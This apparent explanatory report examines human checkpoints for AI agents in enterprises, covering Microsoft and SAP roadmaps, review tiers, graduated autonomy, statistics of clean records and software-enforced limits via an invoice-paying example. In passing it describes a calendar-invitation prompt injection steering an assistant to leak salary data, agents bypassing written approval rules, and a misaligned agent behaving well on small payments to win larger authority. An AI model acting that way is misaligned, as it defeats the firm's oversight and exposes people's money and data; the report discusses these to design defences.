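# Human checkpoints in the autonomous enterprise: the proposals and whether firms would adopt them

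## What autonomous-enterprise roadmaps promise, and what a human checkpoint is

An autonomous enterprise is a firm in which AI agents carry out whole business processes, such as paying suppliers or closing the month's accounts, while people set the direction. An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model, usually a large language model of the kind behind chatbots, to plan and take actions over several steps through software tools. An agent can draft a reply to a supplier, as a chatbot can, but it can also send the reply, correct the order and pay the bill.

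Microsoft and SAP, two of the largest sellers of business software, have both published roadmaps towards an autonomous enterprise. Agents are already spreading fast. In November 2026 Microsoft announced that Agent 365, its platform for managing agents, held more than 50 million of them, according to Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (2026). Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) found that active agents in Microsoft 365, the company's office software, grew fifteenfold in the year to March 2026. But an agent counts as active if it was used on only one day, or ran once without a user, in a 28-day window. The growth figure therefore shows that firms are trying out more agents, but it is weak evidence of how much of their business the agents run.

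### Microsoft's three phases

Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) describes three phases in becoming what it calls a "Frontier Firm". At first, an AI assistant helps people do the same work faster. Then agents join teams as "digital colleagues" and take on specific tasks at human direction. Finally, agents run entire processes while people set their direction, "checking in as needed". In a supply chain, for instance, agents would handle logistics from end to end, while a person guided them, dealt with exceptions and managed supplier relationships. Microsoft expects many firms to be in all three phases at once, for different kinds of work.

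The detail is in an undated guide for executives, Microsoft's *Becoming a Frontier Firm*, which labels the phases "human with assistant", "human-agent teams" and "human-led, agent-operated". Here human control has fairly definite places:

- **Human with assistant.** Decision rights stay as they were. An employee asks the assistant for a draft or a summary and decides what to do with it.
- **Human-agent teams.** A manager must sign off a financial forecast that an agent has prepared. Microsoft suggests thresholds for bringing in a person, for example when the AI's confidence is below 90% or a transaction exceeds $10,000. A purchasing agent may approve low-value orders on its own under company policy.
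- **Human-led, agent-operated.** Machines make the day-to-day decisions on pricing, credit approvals, service requests and maintenance schedules. People keep the strategic, creative and ethical ones. A sample rule lets AI approve expenses up to $5,000 and sends anything larger to a manager.

The dollar amounts are illustrations, and one covers transactions while the other covers expenses, so the drop from $10,000 to $5,000 doesn't indicate tighter control. The default for human review does change between the phases. In the middle phase, the designer of a workflow marks the points where a person has to check it. In the last phase, people review routine decisions only by exception, and Microsoft imagines a single manager overseeing hundreds of agents through dashboards, with independent audits and regular board reviews. This is in tension with Microsoft's warning in the 2025 report that too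 many agents per person would overwhelm people's capacity for judgment.

Microsoft's *How Frontier Firms are rebuilding the operating model* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the 2026 report, describes four working patterns instead of three phases. An *author* produces the work and calls on AI for help. An *editor* states the intent, then corrects and approves the AI's first draft. A *director* writes a specification and hands over whole tasks for AI to execute in the background. An *orchestrator* designs a system of agents that work in parallel and pass exceptions up. Approval is an explicit step only for the editor. The orchestrator sees what the agents flag, which is a much weaker guarantee because the agents may miss something. Microsoft says firms should not try to move every task to the orchestrator pattern, and leaders should choose the pattern that suits each stream of work.

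The executives' guide does not make approval depend on whether an action can be undone. It also doesn't limit how far one agent may pass a task to another, although in the last phase agents hand work along and deal directly with a supplier's ordering system. Microsoft does advise a trial period in which people keep making the real decisions while the firm checks whether the agent would have been right, with autonomy growing "as trust grows", but it sets no pass mark for the trial. In the 2026 report, Microsoft likewise asks every firm who reviews the agents' performance, who may change the workflows they run, and how a local success spreads through the organisation, but leaves the answers to the firm.

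### SAP's Autonomous Enterprise

SAP is the German company whose software holds the accounts, orders and stock records of many large firms. It launched its "Autonomous Enterprise" programme on 13 May 2026. In the announcement, SAP (2026) promised more than 50 assistants that would coordinate over 200 specialised agents across finance, supply chain, procurement, personnel and customer experience. One assistant is meant to cut the time it takes to close a firm's books from weeks to days by automating journal entries, reconciliation and error correction. In his keynote, chief executive Christian Klein described a vision "where agents run the business" (SAP, 2026).

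The fullest account of what is left for people is in an essay by two SAP executives, Manoj Swaminathan and Eric van Rossum, which SAP (2026) published the same month. In their account, people set priorities, policies and guardrails, assistants coordinate, and agents do the defined work. Human judgment is needed for decisions that require accountability and for exceptions outside the set parameters. SAP's explainer *What is an Autonomous Enterprise?* describes people as keeping direction, judgment and accountability without taking part in every routine step. According to the explainer, manual reviews and approvals slow work down when a firm adds its controls after deployment, so it recommends building approval thresholds into the agents from the start. SAP's *A pragmatic roadmap to an autonomous enterprise* reserves human intervention for escalations. None of these documents describes a firm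 without people, and SAP explicitly rejects that reading in its training material.

In SAP's scheme, people therefore exercise control mostly before an action, through the policy, and after it, through the audit trail. In between, a person steps in when something falls outside the rules. The launch announcement contains no approval point or spending threshold, and in it SAP promises that work will move forward even when nobody is steering it. SAP also advertises links that let its agents work with those of other companies, with no limit on the hand-offs between them. By October, SAP (2026) had added the sentence "Customers control the level of autonomy." Leaving that choice to customers is reasonable, since a software maker cannot know how much risk each customer will bear, but it means that SAP's roadmap doesn't show whether a person will see a given payment before the money leaves.

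Two of SAP's assurances are weaker than they sound. In the executives' essay, every outcome is traceable to a human decision, but a policy that a finance director approved in January would count as the decision behind a payment in June. SAP also describes agents' actions as "governed, auditable, and reversible" but does not explain how they would be reversed. Getting money back from a stranger's bank account is harder than cancelling a ledger entry.

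Much of the programme is also still new. In October SAP reported that Joule Work, the interface through which employees direct the agents, was live for its own 110,000 staff and only beginning to reach customers; the drug maker Novartis had recently launched a pilot of an assistant for choosing suppliers. ITWeb's *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule* reports that the underlying platform is now generally available, but Forrester's *SAP Sapphire 2026* (2026) cautions that the earlier release dates covered functions ready for a demonstration, not for full use at the largest companies.

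### Authority and autonomy

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. (SAP's closest product is the Invoicing Assistant for accounts payable, which SAP (2026) planned to release in June 2026.) The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives a standard list of an agent's parts, and the invoice agent has all of them. Its *model* reads the invoice and plans the steps. Its *instructions* are to pay only for goods that the firm ordered and received. Its *memory* holds earlier dealings with the supplier. Its *tools* are the mailbox, the purchasing database, the ledger and the bank's payment service. Its *protocols* are the standard formats through which it exchanges messages with those tools and with other agents. There are also *controls*, such as access rights and required approvals, and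 a *log* of what the agent did.

An agent's authority is the range of things it can do at all, which depends on its tools, permissions and spending caps. IMDA uses the term "action-space" for this. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to reach its goal within those limits. It depends on how detailed the instructions are and how often a person takes part. A firm can change either one and leave the other alone:

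| | Little autonomy | Much autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow authority** (can read invoices and draft payments, cannot send them) | Follows a fixed checklist and asks a clerk about every mismatch | Works out for itself why an invoice and an order differ, then drafts the payment |
| **Wide authority** (can pay any supplier any amount and change bank details) | Follows the checklist; a clerk approves each payment | Judges whether the invoice is genuine, and pays |

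An agent's scope of action and its autonomy affect risk differently. IMDA's list of risk factors puts the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions under the severity of a possible harm, and autonomy under its likelihood. For example, a highly autonomous invoice agent may make many mistakes, but it can't empty the company's bank account if it has no access to it.

In what follows, the invoice agent can pay up to $5,000 on its own, and only to suppliers on the firm's approved list. A larger payment needs the accounts manager's approval. The agent cannot change a supplier's bank details.

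### What counts as a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a defined point at which an agent needs a human decision before it can continue its work or gain more authority. An agent that must wait for the accounts manager to approve a $7,000 invoice before paying it faces a checkpoint on an action. If the finance director must agree before the firm raises the agent's limit from $5,000 to $20,000, that is a checkpoint on authority. The roadmaps cover approving actions much more fully than approving increases in authority.

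The words "cannot go on" exclude much of what vendors describe as human oversight. Dashboards, audit trails and a manager's freedom to step in can be useful, but they are not checkpoints, because the payment goes out whether or not anybody looks. IMDA sorts human involvement into four levels: a person approves every action, approves the significant steps, approves only critical steps and failures, or only observes, perhaps with an audit afterwards. The invoice agent is at the third level for payments above $5,000 and at the fourth for everything below.

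Microsoft's 90% confidence threshold is a borderline case because, unlike a $10,000 limit, it depends on the model's own estimate, and a well-forged invoice is the sort that would produce a confident wrong answer. Any approval rule that exists only in the agent's written instructions has a similar weakness, since the agent may bypass or "forget" it. IMDA therefore advises firms to enforce approvals through the surrounding system where they can.

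The debate is about where to put a limited number of human decisions, since nobody proposes a checkpoint at every step. IMDA wants human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, but it acknowledges that continuous oversight of all agent work becomes impractical at scale and that agents act too fast for people to catch every unauthorised action in time.

### Why the last phase worries some readers

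One danger is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as institutions stop depending on their work and decisions. Each handover makes sense by itself. For example, the clerks who can spot a false invoice retire, nobody trains new ones, and after some years the managers are signing policies they cannot check. This can happen without any agent misbehaving, and competition may push firms along even if their managers would rather stop. The other danger is misalignment, in which an agent pursues aims that neither its developer nor the firm intended. An outsider who wanted to misuse a company would first have to break in, whereas a misaligned agent in the last phase would already be able to make payments, contact suppliers and perhaps direct other agents. Both arguments concern a stage that few established firms have reached. By Microsoft's own account, the companies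 there today tend to be ones built around AI from the beginning, so there is little direct experience that could confirm or rule out either danger.

### Four kinds of proposal, three positions

There are four kinds of proposals for keeping people in control as enterprises become more autonomous. *Review tiers* sort an agent's actions into classes, each with a set degree of human review. *Reversibility requirements* let an agent act alone only when the firm can undo the action and its effects quickly, cheaply and completely enough. *Authority limits* restrict what an agent can do by limiting its tools, permissions and spending. *Delegation audits* check how far authority has been passed from a responsible person through successive agents, and whether someone is still accountable for the result.

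People who accept all four in principle can still disagree about how to combine them. One position is to relax review as agents earn trust. The accounts manager approves every payment at first, then only those above a limit that rises as the agent's record improves. Microsoft's advice comes close to this. A second position is to replace most approvals with limits that software enforces. The manager would no longer review ordinary invoices, and the payment system would refuse any payment without a matching order, an approved supplier and room under a daily cap. The third is to require some human decisions by law, however good the agent's record and however strict the software's limits. Refusing a person credit is a likelier candidate for such a law than paying a $7,000 invoice, which hardly anyone would want to regulate this way. Credit approvals are among the decisions that Microsoft's last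 phase gives to machines.

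## Sorting agent actions into review tiers and relaxing them as trust grows

If an invoice agent proposes 400 payments a day and the accounts manager spends a minute on each, approving them takes almost seven hours, and a minute is too short to catch a careful forgery. People who favour staged autonomy would therefore have the manager concentrate on the few payments where a mistake would be large or permanent, and let the agent handle the rest under lighter review. They would also relax review of each kind of work as the agent proves reliable at it.

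AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns that reviewing every action in the same way either creates a backlog of routine actions or gives serious decisions no more scrutiny than trivial ones. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), citing the published roadmap of the open-source agent platform OpenClaw, reports that users switch on unattended mode when approval prompts arrive faster than they can read them, and then read none. If that is typical, a firm that never relaxes review may end up with less of it than a firm that relaxes it for password resets and keeps it for large payments. This argument holds even if agents are as unreliable as their critics think.

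Staged autonomy also resembles what firms already do with new staff. *The Agentic Trust Framework*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, names its levels like job grades, from "Intern" to "Principal". The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, compares deploying an agent to onboarding an employee, but warns that the likeness is only structural, since an agent has no moral responsibility and no reputation to protect. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that agents don't face penalties as human decision makers do. An agent therefore lacks an honest clerk's reasons to stay honest. Its good record shows only how it behaved on the work it happened to get, and its vendor may replace the underlying model next month.

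### Which actions need a person

The most detailed public guidance on sorting actions is IMDA's framework, now in version 1.5 (May 2026), which incorporates comments from more than 60 companies. It lists factors that affect how severe a mistake would be, which are the scope and reversibility of the agent's actions, the field's tolerance for error, and the agent's access to sensitive data and outside systems. It also lists factors that make a mistake more likely, which are greater autonomy, complex tasks, exposure to outside systems, agents that another company supplies or runs, and many interacting parts. Outside access is on both lists because an agent can leak data through it and can also pick up hidden malicious instructions.

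The invoice agent does poorly on several of these factors. It handles money and sees bank details, and strangers write much of what it reads. But it has few tools and a fairly simple task. IMDA gives no weights for combining the factors, so two careful firms could place the same agent in different tiers.

IMDA's four levels of human involvement, which run from approving every action to only observing, describe how closely a person works with the agent. A separate list describes which actions should wait for approval:

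- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing anything that could create legal liability.
- Irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages and making payments.
- Unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's job or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- Anything the user has chosen to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

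The framework isn't quite consistent about payments. The list puts them among the irreversible actions that need approval, but at the third level of involvement a person approves only payments above a set amount. The invoice agent, which pays up to $5,000 on its own, is allowed under the second rule but not the first. The sensible reading is that approval depends on a payment's size as well as whether it can be reversed, but a firm that follows it accepts that it will sometimes permanently lose up to $5,000. IMDA advises refusing an action by default when no approver is reachable or no approval policy covers it.

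### Dayos's three tiers

IMDA's fullest example comes from Dayos, a Singapore company that sells an automation platform called Hero. Dayos used Hero to build an agent for its own staff's IT requests, in place of the ticketing software it had been renting from ServiceNow. Before the agent went live, Dayos scored every type of ticket on three questions. How bad would a mistake be? Can someone undo the action? Is it realistic for a person to review each step? The scores determined the tier:

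| Tier | Share of tickets | Typical tickets | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.** Low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolve the ticket. The agent proposes a solution, the user confirms or objects, and the agent adjusts until the ticket closes. No engineer takes part. |
| **2.** Moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the list of accounts in the ledger, wrong data mappings between systems, failed connections | Check the logs, find the probable cause and propose a fix. A qualified engineer must sign off before anything runs. |
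| **3.** High severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Releases of new software, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing. |

Every two weeks a reviewer audits a cross-section of the Tier 1 tickets, with a record of how the agent classified each one and how confident it was. Dayos retired the old system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. That figure excludes the cost of running Hero, and Dayos has a product to sell. The case study also gives no error rate for any tier, so it shows that a firm can run such a scheme but not how safe it is.

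Access requests are a weak spot in Tier 1. Dayos can revoke access that the agent should not have granted, but it cannot undo what an employee has already read, such as a salary file. The employee who requested the access also confirms the result, and is badly placed to judge whether the request was proper. The next audit may be two weeks away and may not include that ticket. Changes to permissions belong in Tier 3, so the level of review depends on whether a request counts as routine access or as a change of permissions. People scored the types of ticket, but the agent reads and routes each new one.

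### Sorting whole agents, or single actions

The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's cases, sorts whole agents into five levels of agency, which reflect the range of an agent's actions and permissions, the human oversight it gets and the data it can reach. The level determines how much scrutiny an agent faces before deployment. Agents at the lowest levels go through a light procedure, those at the middle levels go through an impact assessment, and those at higher levels go to the company's system architects, with testing where appropriate. MSD doesn't consider monitoring enough for the highest levels, so before enabling them it is installing software that enforces its policies while an agent runs. Agents that come inside another vendor's product must stay inside it by default.

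The advantage of sorting whole agents into tiers is that somebody considers each agent's powers together. Reading the supplier database and sending email may each look harmless, but an agent that can do both can email the database to a stranger. The drawback is that one dangerous ability can put all of an agent's routine work under heavy review.

AWS sorts individual actions into three tiers. *Autonomous* actions are low-risk and reversible, and go ahead without notice. *Notify* actions carry medium risk and also go ahead, but an operator is notified. *Approve* actions are high-risk or irreversible and wait for a person, which makes this the only tier with a checkpoint. Software applies the tier before the action runs, and an automatic filter removes clear policy violations so reviewers mainly see doubtful cases. If a reviewer doesn't answer in time, the request goes to a second reviewer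 or falls back to a safe default, which for a payment presumably means waiting.

The World Economic Forum's playbook adds a class of prohibited actions. Each deployment has a written authorisation that sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. For every action with serious consequences, the firm also records whether anyone can reverse it, what check applies, who approves it and where a doubtful case goes. Prohibiting an action guards against a tired manager approving it, because the agent has no way to take it. The Forum accepts that at scale some of these checks will be software rules with no person involved, so a firm can follow the playbook and still have fewer human checkpoints than someone reading its authorisations would expect.

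For the invoice agent, the most useful distinction comes from Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, who separate changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts and pending records, from committed ones such as payments. They treat reversibility as a property of the action itself, whoever authorises it. The accounts manager's signature on a $7,000 payment makes the payment no easier to recover. With AWS's three tiers and the Forum's prohibited class, the agent's work might divide like this:

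| Action | If the agent gets it wrong | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice and match it to an order | No harm until someone acts on it | Autonomous |
| Draft a payment or a pending ledger entry | A clerk can edit or delete the draft | Autonomous |
| Email a supplier about a mismatch | Slight embarrassment, though nobody can unsend the email | Notify |
| Pay an approved supplier up to $5,000 | The firm has to ask for its money back | Notify |
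| Pay an approved supplier more than $5,000 | The same, with more money at stake | Approve |
| Make a small but odd payment, such as the third in a week to a supplier that bills monthly | Possible fraud | Approve |
| Add a supplier or change bank details | Every later payment may go to a thief | Prohibited |

The fourth row is the debatable one, because a fraudster who knows the limit can split a $20,000 bill into five invoices of $4,000, each small enough to go through. The sixth row is meant to catch this, but it works only if something detects the pattern.

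### What it takes to move up a tier

Under the usual rule, often called graduated autonomy, developers build in points where an agent must stop and ask for approval, and use data on its performance to decide when to relax them. The deployer chooses a mix of oversight (approval of individual actions, live monitoring, review in batches, a second AI that helps the reviewer) based on how risky, reversible and complex the action is. When one agent hands work to another, whoever runs the coordinating software must keep oversight consistent along the chain. One difficulty is that a developer that earns more when its agents do more has an incentive to interpret the performance data favorably.

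In practice, the agent's record may matter less than the controls around it. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency and another of IMDA's cases, gave its staff coding agents in October 2025, but only for low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. During that phase, it built central logging and a protected environment for such connections, and tested its safeguards by attacking them. It then began to extend the agents to other agencies, with contractors to follow. The main change was that GovTech was better prepared to contain a mistake. Dayos will similarly reconsider Tier 3 as safeguards improve.

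Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, complain that existing scales of autonomy describe the levels and leave out what moves an agent between them. Their own rule is explicit. It treats each skill separately and takes the agent's outputs in windows of *N* at a time. The correction rate of a window is the share of outputs that a person had to correct:

ρ = corrected outputs ÷ *N*

An agent can move up a tier only if its latest correction rate is below a fixed ceiling and lower than it was three windows earlier. If the firm has a reliable automatic quality score, enough outputs must pass that too. A person must then authorise the move and record it, since the agent cannot promote itself. Suppose the window is 100 invoices and the ceiling is 3%. If the manager corrected eight invoices in the first window and two in the fourth, the agent qualifies, and the finance director can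 then approve or refuse the promotion.

Read literally, the rule excludes any agent that needed no corrections from the start, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. A firm could easily fix that. A larger problem, which Weber and Taneja raise themselves, is that a low correction rate may mean either that the agent is good or that the reviewer has stopped reading. They recommend occasionally planting known errors to see if the reviewer reacts. Their experiment, which used 40 to 60 prompts in each arm and a second AI model as judge, measured the quality of answers, so it doesn't show whether agents promoted this way stay safe.

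*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents in live use that repair faults in a large cloud provider's network. Malik works in Microsoft's Azure networking group. The agents start by suggesting repairs and can move up through four further levels: acting with prior approval, acting with review afterwards, acting alone on approved kinds of fault, and refining their own procedures. To move up, an agent must meet set thresholds for a minimum period on its success rate, its speed, how often it acts wrongly or needlessly, how often the system rolls back its work, and how often people override it. The agents resolved more than 90% of well-understood faults without a person, in minutes instead of hours. They took unnecessary action in fewer than 5% of cases, and none of those actions affected customers.

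That is a good result and probably the best support here for granting agents autonomy based on their track record. But the system requires every action to be reversible, limits how many devices one action can affect, and automatically restores the previous state when a check fails. The agents gained autonomy in a setting where mistakes do little damage, whereas a bank transfer to a stranger can't be rolled back this way.

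### Who decides, and when review tightens again

The World Economic Forum would have a named risk owner approve an agent's initial authority and every later expansion, while a separate operations owner supervises the agent day to day. Splitting the roles helps because the people who run an agent usually benefit when it does more. The Forum also asks firms to decide in advance what happens when the two owners disagree.

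Other schemes automate the decision to promote an agent. Malik describes promotion as automatic, and in *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, an agent gets a level for a class of tasks when its test scores meet the requirement. People still choose the thresholds, but no one has to decide when the agent's authority grows. This removes the human checkpoint on authority, which the vendors' roadmaps already cover in little detail.

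Some writers doubt that a good record is enough to justify relaxing review. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) caps an agent's autonomy at the level of accountability the firm is prepared to accept, however capable the agent is. It expects most real applications to stay on the lower three of its five levels, and even on the third, people supervise the work and can interrupt it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) suggests that a more capable agent may even deserve less authority if its actions are hard to verify. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that before an agent gets more autonomy, its reviewers should be able to predict what a proposed action will affect, find the way to undo it and locate the evidence for it. An accounts manager who can't do this for an agent's payments has no basis for reviewing fewer of them, even after a year without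 a known mistake.

Several schemes specify when to tighten review. Weber and Taneja's scheme automatically demotes a skill when corrections exceed a limit or the inputs start to look unfamiliar, and requires a new human authorisation to restore it. In Malik's system, an agent that fails too often on one kind of fault loses its autonomy for that kind, and a general spike in failures can return the whole system to an advisory role. *Soei* covers the case of a model upgrade that worsens an agent's scores. The Forum asks for renewed authorisation after incidents, new tools or a change in the agent's scope. IMDA likewise lists events that should trigger a review, including model updates and degraded performance, but leaves the outcome to the firm. AWS describes no step for moving an action into a stricter tier. The Dayos case mentions conditions for opening Tier 3 but none for closing Tier 1.

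Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, also in IMDA's framework, shows how small design choices can gradually relax review. A user's permission to edit files lasts for one session. Permission to run a command on the computer can be permanent for that project or command, although a command can do far more damage than an edit. CodeBuddy partly makes up for this by asking again when a command looks suspicious, even if the user approved a similar one before.

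Automatic demotion depends on somebody noticing failures, and better thresholds won't fix that. In Weber and Taneja's top tier, people step in only for exceptions, so there are few corrections to count. If the agent pays a forged $4,000 invoice, the payment looks like a success until the real supplier asks for its money. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* proposes that firms also track the tasks that agents declined, escalated, reversed or abandoned, and how severe the failures were. That would give firms a fuller record, but it would still miss any fraud that nobody has discovered.

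Another worry is that in practice review only loosens. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes people moving from approving each action, to watching a stream of them, to reading a summary afterwards. People check less when a system is usually right, and an approval that takes minutes looks like a bottleneck when the machine takes seconds. Tightening review again is harder. If a spike in errors returns the invoice agent to advice only, a manager has to handle 400 payments a day with clerks who may have left or lost practice. Firms could keep enough trained people and rehearse the switch, and supporters of this approach can fairly say that good schemes would require it. Malik describes how agents are demoted but doesn't report how often this happened or how the engineers coped.

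### What a clean record says about rare, large mistakes

If an agent fails at a rate ε and its actions are independent, the chance of *N* clean actions in a row is (1 − ε)^*N*. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* applies this to a rule that relaxes review after ten clean approvals. Setting (1 − ε)^10 equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 26% on the failure rate, so ten clean approvals cannot rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, an agent that fails a quarter of the time. But for someone who started with no idea of the failure rate, the chance that the eleventh action fails is one in twelve, or 8.3%.

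For longer records the bound is roughly 3 ÷ *N*, so a bound of 0.5% takes about 600 clean actions. Even that rate may be too high, because 1,000 unattended actions would then bring five failures on average and a 99.3% chance of at least one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) makes the same point about tests of dangerous abilities, where a record of no successes is evidence about single attempts but deployment allows many. An agent's repeated actions on one account also tend to resemble each other, so the firm needs more clean actions than the formula gives.

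At 400 payments a day, the invoice agent reaches 600 small ones in two days. If the firm makes 40 payments a year above $5,000, a full year of those without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 7%, and getting the bound down to 0.5% would take 15 such years. Results on small payments can't make up for the missing evidence, because large payments more often involve new suppliers, unusual contracts and staged deliveries. A fraudster also has more reason to work hard on a forgery worth $80,000.

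A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety when harms are very rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares two possible harm rates, one half the other, over 520 trials. If the higher rate is one in 10,000, a set of trials with no harms raises the odds of the lower rate by less than 3%, while a single harm nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate. So a firm should tighten review quickly after one serious failure and relax it slowly after many successes. This supports automatic demotion more than automatic promotion.

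All these calculations hold only if the failure rate stays the same when review relaxes. With a misaligned agent it could rise, since the agent might behave well on small payments to gain control of large ones. The World Economic Forum tells firms to account for possible deceptive behaviour during evaluation and to treat deliberate underperformance as a warning sign. It is hard to say how likely such deception is in an ordinary invoice agent, and a longer clean record would provide little evidence either way.

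Defenders of staged autonomy can answer much of this. Their better schemes keep a separate record for each class of action, so making 10,000 small payments never qualifies an agent to make a large one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* goes further and permanently requires human approval for some classes, whatever the agent's record. It advises most teams to keep most consequential actions short of full autonomy for now, because the evidence is thin and specific to each action. A firm can gather evidence faster by feeding hundreds of forged large invoices into a test copy of its payment system, although this covers only the forgeries that its testers think of.

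Agents should be compared with the people who would otherwise decide, and nobody asks a new accounts manager for 15 years of large payments without a problem. But one manager's blind spot affects one firm, while many agents share the same underlying model. The World Economic Forum points out that a flaw in that model can spread through all of a company's agents at once.

These replies leave a narrower position, that an agent's record can justify less review of frequent, small actions whose failures show up quickly. The $80,000 invoice still needs the manager's approval however well the agent has done, though only the firm's own policy requires it.

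## Limiting agents' authority in software instead of asking for approval

A manager approving an $80,000 payment may be tired, hurried or fooled by a good forgery. Proponents of software limits would replace most approvals with them so that firms rely less on that manager. People would write the limits and handle the exceptions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. But in Anthropic's own experiment, the software blocked dangerous commands far more often than human reviewers did.

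A limit enforced in software works as well on the 400th payment of the day as on the first, and it still applies if the agent acts on a forged email with new bank details for a supplier. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) add that training gives agents goals that only approximate what their designers intended, and conclude that limits on an agent's authority should be enforced outside the model.

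They illustrate this with an imaginary calendar assistant. A user asks it to summarise the week's meetings, but one invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The assistant follows the instruction and tries to look up the salary. The software blocks the lookup because the task covers only reading the calendar. It then blocks the email too, because the user never gave the assistant permission to send any. Both blocks work even if nobody recognises the invitation as an attack.

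Limits also delay work much less than approvals do. Surapani and colleagues say a thorough policy check takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At a tenth of a second each, checks on 400 payments would take 40 seconds in total, compared with almost seven hours for the manager to approve them.

### The kinds of limit

Under the basic rule, *least privilege*, an agent gets only the tools and data its task requires. Surapani and colleagues apply it at several levels. The invoice agent might have a payment tool but no tool for editing supplier records. It could pay only at the step where an invoice has matched an order, and only certain amounts to certain recipients. The software can also hide data that the agent doesn't need. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose payroll agent is another of IMDA's cases, keeps salaries and bank details in a protected environment and never passes them to the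 agent.

An agent that can only read the ledger may leak or misreport it, but cannot alter it. Surapani and colleagues would also suspend an agent's write access once it has read untrusted material, until someone or something authorises it again. Applied strictly, this rule would repeatedly interrupt the invoice agent, because strangers write most of its mail. A firm could instead split the job between an agent that reads invoices and a separate payment program that accepts only a supplier number, an order number and an amount. IMDA similarly advises that in systems with several agents, the agents should exchange structured data instead of free text where possible.

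Permissions should also expire. IMDA recommends limiting them to a set period or session and making them non-transferable, so that the invoice agent cannot hand its payment rights to another agent. If the rights lapse when the day's payment run ends, a thief who gets into the system overnight can't use them. The software should also withdraw a permission when the user cancels the task, even if the permission has time left.

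An agent should also have no more authority than the person who authorised it. Under this rule of thumb from IMDA, a clerk who may approve up to $2,000 cannot set up an agent that pays $5,000. The rule is harder to apply when one agent works for several people. If the invoice agent serves both the clerk and the accounts manager, the software has to identify whose request each payment carries out. IMDA acknowledges that this is difficult with current identity systems.

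Rate caps limit how many actions an agent can take in a given time, and spending caps limit how much money it can move. A rate cap gives people more time to notice a problem, though it doesn't make any single payment safer.

The last kind of limit is refusal by default, which covers cases where nobody can be reached or no rule applies. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code runs with no user present and no other mode selected, it refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for approval in advance. It also blocks an action when an automatic safety check fails to return a verdict. Refusal suits payments, where the usual cost is a late fee, much better than it would suit an agent that shuts down overheating machinery.

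### One payment through a policy engine

A policy engine is software that compares each request with written rules and returns a decision. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the AI company SuperAgentX, describes every request by its principal, action, resource and context. If the invoice agent requests payment of a $7,000 invoice, the principal is the agent, acting for the accounts department. The action is a payment, and the resource is the supplier's bank account on file. The context includes the amount, the matching order and the $180,000 that the agent has already paid out that day.

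The engine then goes through the firm's rules in order:

| Rule | When it applies | The $7,000 invoice |
|---|---|---|
| **Deny** | The supplier is not on the approved list, no order matches, or the day's total would exceed $300,000 | Does not apply: the supplier and order are in place, and the total would be $187,000 |
| **Ask** | The amount is above $5,000, or the payment is unusual for this supplier | Applies, so the request goes to the accounts manager |
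| **Allow** | The supplier is approved, an order matches and the amount is $5,000 or less | Not reached |
| **No rule matches** | Anything else | Not reached; the engine would refuse |

Claude Code's permission rules run in the same order. Anthropic explains that the first match decides the outcome, even if a later rule is more specific, so a narrow "allow" rule cannot make an exception to a broad "deny" rule. With this order, the invoice agent's manager never gets a request to pay an unknown supplier and so cannot approve one by mistake. If the manager approves the $7,000, the engine should check the deny rules again before releasing the money, since other payments may have used up the day's allowance in the meantime.

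A decision can also come with duties attached. Raghav and colleagues write this as

Eval(*q*, Π) = (*d*, Γ)

where *q* is the request, Π the firm's policies, *d* the decision and Γ the list of duties, such as getting a person's approval, notifying someone or recording the evidence. A "notify" tier works this way: the engine allows a $4,800 payment and attaches a duty to notify.

Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to place the engine. A check close to the agent has more information about the task, but it can miss a request that reaches the bank by another route. A check at the payment service covers every payment, but it may have little information beyond a valid login, an amount and a recipient. They recommend using several layers. The firm might match invoices to orders in the agent's own software and enforce the spending caps at the payment service.

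### Why a cap on each payment is not enough

With a limit of $5,000 per payment, an agent making 400 payments a day could still pay out up to $2 million daily without anyone's approval. The firm therefore also needs a cumulative cap, which limits the total over a period.

Suppose the firm's small payments average $600, so that an ordinary day comes to $240,000. A daily cap of $300,000 leaves some room for busy days. If something goes wrong and nobody notices for *d* days, the most that the agent can pay out on its own is

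maximum outflow = *d* × min(*r* × *c*, *C*)

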